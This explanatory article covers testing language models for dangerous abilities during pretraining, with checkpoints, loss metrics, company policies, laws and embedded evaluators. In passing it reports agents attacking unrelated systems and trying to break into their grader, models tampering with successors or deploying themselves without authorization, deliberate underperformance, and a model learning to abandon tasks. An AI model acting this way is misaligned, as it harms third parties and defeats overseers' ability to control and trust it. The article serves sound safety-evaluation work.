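# Testing AI models for new capabilities during pretraining, not only after training

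## How is a language model trained, and at which points can it be tested?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. A training program feeds the network a batch of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The program repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times. Abilities such as translation and debugging develop through this training and aren't programmed in directly, so developers test the model to learn which ones it has.

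Developers usually test models for dangerous or surprising abilities after training ends. They can also test during training, when they still have time to act on a warning.

### One run from start to release

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents the training of six open models in unusual detail. The largest, which serves as the example here, has about 375 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them for each token.

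Pretraining came first and used most of the run's computing. The K2 Team trained the model to predict the next token in web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages. The passages were fairly short, and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, stayed at its peak for nearly all of this stage.

Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the text. The team switched to a smaller and more carefully chosen collection of long documents, worked reasoning, instructions, and records of agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, for instance by editing files and running commands. The learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. The team then did long-context training, lengthening the passages until the model could take in about half a million tokens at once.

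Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or an agent, mainly by two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text now demonstrates the behavior the developer wants. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a verifier scores the outcome, and the training program makes whatever led to success more likely. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture on post-training, puts fine-tuning first, as preparation for reinforcement learning. The K2 Team reversed this order for its largest model. It trained five copies by reinforcement learning, each in a different domain such as search or scientific reasoning, merged their weights into one model, tested the result, and used fine-tuning to repair the gaps it found.

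| Stage of the largest K2-Horizon run | Extent | What exists at the end |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining | 15.1 trillion tokens, in passages of about 8,000 | A base model, which continues text |
| Mid-training | 1.09 trillion tokens, in passages of about 32,000 | A base model that has also seen instructions and agent records |
| Long-context training | 0.82 trillion tokens, in passages of about 128,000 and then 512,000 | The final base model |
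| Reinforcement learning | 4.7 days | Five specialists, then one merged model |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 330 billion tokens, 8.6 days | The finished model |
| Release | Compression and safety checks | Public copies at full and reduced numerical precision |

Other developers divide the training run differently. *Olmo 3* (2025) has a mid-training stage of 100 billion tokens followed by a separate long-context stage, while *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) puts long-context training before mid-training. A survey, *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), sorts the stages of many models into general training, annealing (when the learning rate falls) and long-context training. The stages can also overlap in their effects. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), mid-training on passages of 256,000 tokens brought a short-context model within about five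 points of its long-context counterpart on a long-context benchmark, at lengths up to 128,000 tokens, before any dedicated long-context stage. "Mid-training" has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). It is simplest to treat mid-training, including long-context training, as the late part of pretraining, and to use "post-training" only for what comes after.

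The loose boundaries matter for testing because "the base model" can mean several different things. The largest K2-Horizon model scored 70.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, after the first of its four mid-training stages and 84.9% after the last, with no post-training in between. General pretraining is also no longer limited to plain web text. Nearly 17% of the K2-Horizon pretraining corpus consists of solved problems with the reasoning written out. Lambert doubts that a "true base model", one with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists inside or outside the companies.

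### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one moment in the training run. Anyone with the file can load it and test it as a standalone model while training continues.

Developers save checkpoints mostly so they can recover when machines fail or the loss jumps, usually by going back to an earlier copy and trying again. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, or roughly every 8 billion tokens for the largest model. During that model's pretraining, the team went back past the latest checkpoint 40 times. A checkpoint can therefore come from a stretch of training that isn't part of the finished model's training history.

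To save space, the team deleted most of the older copies and kept milestones for evaluation, usually one every 5,000 steps, or about 168 billion tokens. If an ability appears between two milestones, later tests can date it only to that interval. The team published 380 copies across the six models, from every stage of training, so outsiders can test the unfinished versions. Outsiders can seldom do this with the leading commercial models.

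### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

The cheapest measurement needs no saved copy at all, since the training program computes it at every step. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token:

loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the actual second token, and so on. If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. These add up to 2.30, so the loss is their mean, about 0.77 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every actual token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

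Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^0.77, or about 2.16. This is roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among a little over two tokens at each prediction.

Both numbers depend on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose a second model cuts the same text into six pieces instead of three and gives the whole text the same probability. Its total is still 2.30 nats, but the mean drops to 0.38 and the perplexity to 1.47, so it looks much better although it predicts the text no better. Bits per byte removes this distortion by dividing the total by ln 2 to convert it to bits, which gives 3.32, and then by the length of the text in bytes. If the text takes up 12 bytes, both models score 0.28 bits per byte.

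No such conversion makes losses comparable when the text itself changes. The K2 Team changed the data mixture halfway through pretraining. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the old mixture and 1.10 over the first hundred steps of the new one, then fell to 0.98 by the end of pretraining. The rise did not mean that the model had forgotten what it knew. *K2-Horizon* warns against comparing these levels directly, mainly because the model was now being scored on different text, but also because the team reset part of the training machinery at the same moment. The same warning applies to mid-training, where the loss fell as far as 0.41. Loss is therefore a good gauge only within a single stage, and how well it tracks any particular ability is a separate question.

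### Scores, and what they are scores of

To learn whether a model can do a certain thing, developers give it tasks. Because a model picks its tokens partly at random, it may fail a task at one attempt and solve it at the next, and so testers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that it solves at least once in k attempts. The usual estimate runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and computes the chance that k attempts drawn from those n include at least one of them:

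pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. A task with two successes in eight attempts scores 0.25 on pass@1, about 0.79 on pass@4 and 1 on pass@8. The tester then averages each score over all tasks.

The choice of k can greatly change the score. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran base models eight times each on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults to repair. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, had a pass@1 of 7.38% and a pass@8 of 24.20%, but it solved no task in all eight runs. Whether this model "can" repair software depends on how reliably it must succeed, and for a dangerous ability, occasional success may be enough to matter.

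A model's ability is everything its weights would let it do under the best conditions anyone could arrange. Testers cannot observe this directly. A test brings out some of it, and how much depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools or extra fine-tuning that testers use to draw an ability out. In experiments by Qin and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B-Base repaired 21.85% of the faults at the first attempt with one scaffold (the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results) and 32.95% with another, using the same weights. The second scaffold was not better for every model, since Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base did worse with it.

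Tests are most likely to underestimate base models. Ordinary agent tests are designed for models that follow instructions and keep to a chat format, and base models tend to produce garbled commands in them. A low score may therefore reflect the format more than the model's ability. A high score is stronger evidence, provided the answers were not in the training data or the prompt, so it makes sense to read most test results as a lower bound on ability.

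Post-training changes what users see by teaching a model when to refuse, how long to think and what tone to take, so a released model may decline a task that it could do perfectly well. Training can also accidentally make a model do less than it is able to. In *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, Marshall (2026) interviewed Ioannis Antonoglou, chief technology officer of the American company Reflection AI, about an open model that the company had penalised for using unnecessary tokens during reinforcement learning. Antonoglou said that a team that applies such a penalty naively gets a model that "will just learn to not solve the task", because giving up is the easiest way to be brief. Someone who saw only that model would probably underestimate what it could do before the penalty.

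### Where the two practices fall on the timeline

The last row of the table above covers testing the finished model, after the final change to the weights and before release. By then the model follows instructions, so ordinary tests work, and the model being tested is the one people will use. The K2 Team ran ability benchmarks throughout training but made its safety checks at this point. Ciarfaglia and colleagues used a small set of indicators during pretraining to confirm that the model was learning as expected, and saved the full comparison with other models for the end.

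Developers can start measuring a model almost as soon as training begins. For its largest model, the K2 Team had a program read the recent loss every 30 minutes and restart training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) if the loss stayed too high. This check detects training failures but would not detect a new ability. To test for abilities, developers have to take a checkpoint and give it benchmark questions, let it attempt agent tasks, fine-tune it briefly to see what it might become capable of, or examine the activity inside the network. All of these methods use an unfinished model to judge a later one, so they can miss whatever the rest of training adds.

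The share of training compute spent after pretraining has grown. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor), which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts at 3.75% of the pretraining compute. Testing after pretraining therefore meant testing near the end of training. By late 2026, reinforcement learning could take more compute than pretraining. Reflection pretrained its model Beam on 6,144 processors for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 of the same type for another four. By Lambert's count, the reinforcement learning took more than 1.7 times the GPU-hours of the pretraining. Lambert estimates a ratio of about four for Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines Lab. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* also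 puts the post-training compute of that coding model above the compute used to pretrain its base model.

GPU-hours somewhat overstate the shift, because processors spend much of reinforcement learning generating attempts, which makes its share of the arithmetic smaller than its share of the hours. Some developers also give post-training a much smaller share. Ciarfaglia and colleagues used under 2% of their GPU-hours on it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that, for its small models, the best split of a fixed compute budget gave reinforcement learning between 20% and 28%, with a larger share for larger models. But for a model like Beam, a test on the day pretraining ended would have come before more than 60% of the two stages' GPU-hours had been used.

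## Why test a model before its training is finished, and who requires it?

Shevlane, Farquhar, Garfinkel and colleagues from AI companies, universities and nonprofits proposed in *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023) that developers look for dangerous abilities in smaller models before a large training run, and then in the large model as it trains, so that a worrying result could still delay or change the run. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that tests just before release come too late if thieves have already stolen the model, insiders have misused it, or it has acted on its own inside the company.

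### Harm before release

Anyone who gains access to the server where a developer keeps its checkpoints can copy the model's weights. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists model weights and training infrastructure as valuable targets for state and other attackers, and calls on developers to secure the whole development environment. Someone who steals the weights can also use the model without the filters, monitoring and account bans of a commercial service.

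Companies use models internally, often long before release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, warned in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a misaligned model could start an unauthorized deployment inside the company or tamper with its successor. The paper's main example is an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. The damage was small. Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. But these models could already carry out cyberattacks as agents, so the incident is better evidence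 for testing before internal use than for testing in the first weeks of pretraining.

How much testing during training matters depends on the risk. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, distinguishes risks by when they can arise. Misuse by people with few resources generally requires wide access to the model, so developers can address it close to release. A model that can act autonomously, deceive testers, or help a sophisticated adversary who steals its weights can cause trouble earlier. Someone who thinks misuse by people with few resources is the only serious risk has little reason to test during training.

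Another objection is practical: a half-trained model is even harder to use than a finished base model. This is a fairly good reason not to worry early in a run, but it gets weaker as the run goes on, because a thief who steals a checkpoint can finish training it. A checkpoint stolen on day 80 of a 100-day run gives the thief four fifths of the pretraining for free, and a well-funded thief can pay for the rest and for the fine-tuning. The largest K2-Horizon model, after all, was already strong in graduate-level science before any post-training.

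Testers face the same difficulty. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may learn little from running a benchmark on an early-stage model before fine-tuning, and that testing during training needs more research. Thieves have an advantage because they can keep a checkpoint indefinitely, while a developer's testers may have only a week with it.

### Time to prepare safeguards

Some protections take longer to build than a test takes to run. A company may have to restrict staff access, rebuild its servers or train filters against misuse, and an early warning gives it more time to do so. Security measures especially need to be in place before a model becomes dangerous, because improving them later won't recover a copy that has already been stolen.

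METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies that are still behind the leaders, requires a developer to reach the necessary level of security before it develops a model that crosses a danger threshold. Before scaling up a leading model, the developer must also write a "safety case", a documented argument that the next round of training will not cross a threshold without the necessary protections. The argument draws on test results, transcripts and scaling laws, which are formulas that predict performance from training compute, so the developer tests a model partly to learn about the next one. A third party must approve the safety case.

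Testing during training does take extra computing power, but simple question sets need little. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, and running a model takes two. The largest K2-Horizon model has 23 billion active weights and was trained on about 17 trillion tokens before post-training, which took roughly 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. If a set of tests makes the model read and write a billion tokens, it takes 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 0.002% of the training. Repeating the tests at all 90 or so milestones of general pretraining would bring the total to 0.18%. Processors are less efficient at generating text than at training, so the true share might be several times higher, but it would still be small.

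Staff time is the larger expense. The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer already considers safe, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can do a specific task that experts think stands between an attacker and serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. For a model near a threshold, this takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results are troubling. In a threat simulation, people attempt a safe stand-in for most of an attack, with and without the model's help. These studies are so expensive that the Forum doubts developers can run them on every model.

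Nobody could do all of this at every checkpoint, and no serious proposal requires it. The usual approach is to run lightweight tests often and more demanding ones when results on the lightweight tests jump. The Forum calls the lightweight measurements "leading indicators" and includes perplexity and benchmark scores among them. Some developers have begun to build dashboards that show them in real time, though this was not yet established practice in April 2025. An unexpectedly low score can also justify a closer look, since the test may be broken or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

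The arrangement depends on the cheap test giving a warning before the model gains the dangerous ability. METR's template tries to ensure this by setting the early thresholds well below the scores of human experts and leading models. The weak point, as the Forum acknowledges, is that developers cannot yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain will mean for real-world abilities.

### Stopping or changing the run

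A developer warned during training also has more options. It can pause the run, tighten security for the rest of it, or remove risky material from the data the model has not yet seen. None of these steps is technically unusual. The K2 Team, for example, changed its data and returned to older checkpoints for reasons unrelated to dangerous abilities.

Changing the data works best when the warning comes early, because filtering the second half of a run does not remove what the model learned in the first. To undo that, the developer has to return to a checkpoint from before the ability developed and retrain from there. Going back one K2-Horizon milestone would mean redoing about 1% of general pretraining, while going back from day 50 of a 100-day run to day 25 would mean redoing a quarter of the run.

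A developer can lock away or delete a finished model just as well as an unfinished one, so stopping training early prevents harm mainly when holding the weights is itself dangerous. Stopping early also saves the cost of the remaining training, and managers may accept it more easily than shelving a finished model that customers are waiting for.

The main objection to acting on early warnings is that many of them could be false. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, and the developer runs ten tests during training. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the developer acts only after a second independent test agrees, the chance of acting on a false alarm drops to about 2.5%. In practice, the chance will be higher, because two tests of the same checkpoint can share the same flaw.

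Pausing Beam's pretraining for a week and leaving its 6,144 processors idle would waste about a million processor-hours, or some $2 million if an hour costs $2. Whether that is too much depends on what the pause might prevent. METR's template suggests that "catastrophic" might mean billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. If a warning has even a 1% chance of preventing a billion dollars of damage, the expected benefit is $10 million, five times the cost of the idle processors. This estimate leaves out the possibility that a competitor may release its model first, which probably worries a company most. However, the processors need not stand idle, since the developer can use them for other work while it investigates.

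For these reasons, it makes more sense to respond to an early warning with further tests than to stop training. The Forum recommends roughly this approach, with developers investigating a jump in capabilities at once and adding security or restricting internal access if closer testing confirms it.

### How long an ability can go unnoticed

The first company policies scheduled tests by "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. If a better method makes training twice as efficient, each operation counts twice. Companies spaced the tests by multiples of compute because a model's abilities tend to grow about as much when compute doubles from 25 to 50 units as when it doubles from 50 to 100.

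Within a single run, this spacing leaves long gaps near the end. Suppose a run lasts 100 days, compute accumulates at a constant rate, and the methods do not change. If the developer tests each time the compute used so far doubles, with the last test at the end of the run, the tests fall on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase instead, they fall on days 6.25, 25 and 100.

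Suppose a new ability appears on day 26, a day after both developers' scheduled tests. The developer that tests at each doubling finds it on day 50, 24 days later. The developer that tests at each fourfold increase finds it on day 100, 74 days later, when pretraining is over and it is too late to change the data.

| Rule for testing | Test days in a 100-day run | Longest wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
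| Every doubling of compute | 12.5, 25, 50, 100 | 50 days | 17 days |
| Every fourfold increase | 6.25, 25, 100 | 75 days | 30 days |
| Every sixfold increase | 2.8, 16.7, 100 | 83 days | 36 days |
| Every 25 days | 25, 50, 75, 100 | 25 days | 12.5 days |

The averages assume that the ability is equally likely to appear on any day and that the test always detects it. If each test comes f times as far into the run as the one before, the final gap takes up 1 − 1/f of the run. Four equally spaced tests halve the longest wait compared with four tests that each come twice as far into the run as the last. Results also take time. If assessing the day-50 checkpoint takes two weeks and training continues, the developer learns of the ability on day 64.

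In practice the gaps can be wider, because companies count from the last model they fully assessed, not from the start of the current run. If the new run ends with eight times the effective compute of that earlier model, it reaches the fourfold mark on day 50. If it ends with only three times as much, a fourfold rule requires no compute-triggered test during the run.

A change in the data also doesn't trigger a test under a compute rule. Mid-training and long-context training added only about 13% to the tokens used to train the largest K2-Horizon model, far less than a doubling, yet its science score rose sharply during those stages. A schedule that also requires a test at every change of stage would cover this, but it would add a few tests.

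Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, used a safety buffer to cover the gaps between tests. The company aimed to set its warning tests so that a model that triggered them would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. This margin was larger than the fourfold increase in effective compute between tests. Such a buffer works if abilities grow steadily with compute, but it offers much less protection against an ability that arrives suddenly.

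### What companies have promised

That first Anthropic policy called for a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a run, and every three months to account for better fine-tuning and prompting. In December 2023, OpenAI chose the shortest interval of the three, a twofold increase, and said it would test before, during and after training. In May 2024, Google DeepMind set a looser schedule, which aimed to test after every sixfold increase or every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

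Only one of those numbers was still in force by the end of 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve companies' safety policies as they stood that December. Nine of the policies address when or how often to test, and eight set conditions for halting development.

| Company | Timing of tests in its policy, December 2025 | Definite promise to test during pretraining? |
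|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fourfold effective compute since the last full assessment, or six months of better elicitation | Only if the run passes the mark |
| OpenAI | Before covered deployments; at a chosen checkpoint if forecasts point to severe risk | No fixed schedule |
| Google DeepMind | Before the first external release and after material gains; possibly when pretraining or post-training ends | No |
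| Microsoft | Leading indicators during pretraining, after it and before deployment, and at least every six months | Yes |
| Amazon | Ongoing, including during training | Yes, though without an interval |
| Meta | On "a first checkpoint", with more tests if the results call for them | Unclear, since the checkpoint has no date |
| G42 | Throughout the model's life, starting with cheap benchmarks | No fixed schedule |
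| Naver | Every quarter, or sooner after a sixfold rise in performance | Only if the date or the rise falls within the run |
| Magic | A benchmark score at the end of a run triggers further work | No |

Microsoft's promise is the clearest, although it covers only a light first check. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards even during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of ability, whether or not the company plans to release it. But OpenAI can meet that requirement on time only if it learns during development that the model has reached that level, and the policy sets no regular schedule for checking. A promise to halt training has the same weakness if the developer does not test until training ends.

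Anthropic kept the fourfold interval longest. In February 2026 it revised its policy again, dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and built the new version around Risk Reports published every three to six months. This gives outsiders regular reports, but the schedule isn't tied to the stages of a training run, so a 100-day run could begin and end between two reports.

The August 2026 report, which covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, also showed how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold, even with a good deal of evidence. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If well-informed reviewers can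 disagree with a developer about this, a quick test of an unfinished checkpoint will often be inconclusive too.

### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring tests during training. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies plan their computing budgets in advance, so this duty can arise before training ends or even begins. However, the provider does not have to include any test results in the notification. By the estimate above, the largest K2-Horizon model used less than a quarter of the threshold amount of compute.

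Companies may sign the EU's Code of Practice as one way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to run "lighter-touch" evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. According to the text quoted by METR, a company can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or several other measures. If the results warrant it, the company must test more thoroughly or carry out a full risk assessment. It must always complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market.

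Signatories must keep checking, but they choose the intervals. Testing at every doubling or at every fourfold increase could qualify. The lighter evaluations also don't have to meet the Code's standards for full ones, such as state-of-the-art elicitation. This makes frequent testing more practical but a reassuring result less reliable.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds and assess catastrophic risk. They must also summarize their risk assessments by the day they deploy a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using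 their models internally.

The quarterly summaries can cover models that the public has never seen. SB 53 does not require developers to test a model while it is still training, but it does require each large developer to comply with its own published framework. A large developer therefore takes on a legal duty to test during pretraining only if it promises to do so in that framework. This gives the voluntary policies more force, but also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

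New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) lists the law's main duties for developers above the same revenue line: publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither duty involves a test during training. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028 and could expose a company that had promised early tests and skipped them, but an annual audit can't replace a test at a set point in a training run.

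### Evaluators inside the companies

An outsider who receives a model shortly before release cannot test earlier versions, and usually cannot find out what the developer learned from them. In September 2026 Amodei proposed to change this with "embedded evaluators", outside specialists who would work inside an AI company with about the same access as an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors.

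Within days, the company announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators with this kind of access can observe models during training and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this work. Anthropic also acknowledged in the announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

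In October a team from METR began working inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people and that Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

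METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's judgment of it largely on trust. Measurements from inside a training run will often face the same restriction, since Anthropic names compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material.

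OpenAI has taken a narrower approach. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also pledged in September to give evaluators employee-level access. In November, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these agreements do not fulfill the pledge, but he praised the choice of assessors and welcomed the work as voluntary.

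One of the four is Apollo Research, whose *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months at OpenAI studying models during training, testing and internal use. They want to learn whether training rewards a model for undermining its developers' control, whether tests can elicit such behavior, whether it occurs in internal use, and whether the model's written reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research could publicly explain the limits of its access.

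On December 4, EconoTimes reported in *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) that, according to Apollo Research, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo might now be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Two months earlier, Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programs may achieve little if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions.

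This pilot concerns how models behave, so even with full access it would not search pretraining checkpoints for new abilities. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research group Transluce, describes a six-week project that also concerns behavior, in which Transluce staff review OpenAI's alignment tests from post-training. Results from successive post-training versions can show a model's behavior changing during reinforcement learning, but they come too late for the developer to change the pretraining data.

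In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would require embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* bases the law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors, and a general pacing of the frontier. The government could block risky training, whereas Anthropic's policy framework provides for blocking or deterring deployment. After a large jump in ability, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using the stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

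Under a rule of this kind, someone would have to decide whether a new model is much stronger than the last one before the company uses it internally. Some proposals would use pretraining loss to measure this. Amodei's outline is not yet a bill, and until a law like it passes, American developers can largely decide for themselves whether to test a model before its training is finished.

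## How much does training loss reveal about what a model can do?

Developers get the loss at every training step without running extra tests, and they can often estimate its final value before a large run begins. But they mostly want to know what the model will be able to do, and they can only partly infer that from the loss.

### Scaling laws for loss

Researchers fit a scaling law for loss to small training runs and then extend it to larger ones. As Lourie, Cho and colleagues explain in *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), the most widely used form predicts the loss from the size of the model and the amount of data:

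L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which no model could remove because the next word of a text is partly random. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers estimate the constants E, A, B, α and β from the small runs.

Training compute C is roughly 6ND. If a developer divides compute optimally between model size (N) and data (D), the reducible part of the loss, L − E, shrinks in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 29% of the reducible loss, and ten thousand times removes about 75%.

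OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind, for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company used a simpler law, L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the irreducible loss and a and b are fitted constants. It fitted the law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any partial results from it, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data.

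OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's coding ability, measured by how often it would solve problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. This time the small models were trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended. They were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method worked only for problems that every small model could solve at least once in many attempts. It therefore couldn't forecast an ability that the small models lacked altogether, which is the case that matters most for an early warning.

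Even loss is harder to forecast than the GPT-4 result might suggest. Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the laws on models with up to 268 million. Their success depended mainly on how thoroughly they had tuned the small models' hyperparameters, the settings chosen before a run, such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a usable law. With 64 they found a rough one, and they needed 256 to find an accurate one. Small errors in the fit also grow as the forecast extends further beyond the fitted models.

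These laws work best for finished runs, in which the learning rate has come down at the end. Lowering it in the small runs cut the squared error of the forecasts by 98%. Midway through a large run, the learning rate is usually still high, so the loss is higher than it would be in a run planned to finish at that point. Part of the drop in loss late in training comes from lowering the learning rate.

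### Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

The best evidence that loss tracks ability comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using the same tokenizer and architecture. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and tested each one on twelve benchmarks. When they plotted the scores against the loss, the points for all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time did about as well as a large model trained briefly when their losses were equal. They then trained 28 smaller models separately, on between 33 and 500 billion tokens, and found the same pattern.

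On eight of the benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, a similar Chinese exam; GSM8K, a set of school math problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. MMLU questions have four options, so accuracy stayed around 25% until the loss crossed that threshold.

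This helps explain why some abilities had seemed to require a certain model size. If an ability appears at a threshold loss L*, rearranging the scaling law gives the size at which a model reaches it:

N* = [A / (L* − E − B/D^β)]^(1/α)

With a fixed amount of data, only models larger than a threshold size, N*, gain a given ability. More data lowers N*, so a smaller model can gain the same ability by training for longer.

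The 2.2 threshold holds only for these models' data and tokenizer. A developer would have to find its own threshold using one of its earlier models, and it can do this only for abilities that the earlier model already had.

Later work suggests that loss is a reliable guide to ability mainly when the pretraining data stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which models trained on the same data and with equal loss had equal ability, despite having different sizes, architectures and even tokenizers. This condition no longer holds in mid-training, when developers deliberately change the data.

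### How a smooth loss can hide a sudden gain

Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and the tester gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Average number of correct tokens | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 6 | 0.6% |
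| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 60% |

Between the first row and the last, the average number of correct tokens rises from 6 to 9.5, while the success rate rises a hundredfold. A small test makes the change look even more sudden. A model with a success rate of 0.6% has about a 55% chance of failing all 100 questions on a test, so a tester could easily conclude that it can't do the task at all.

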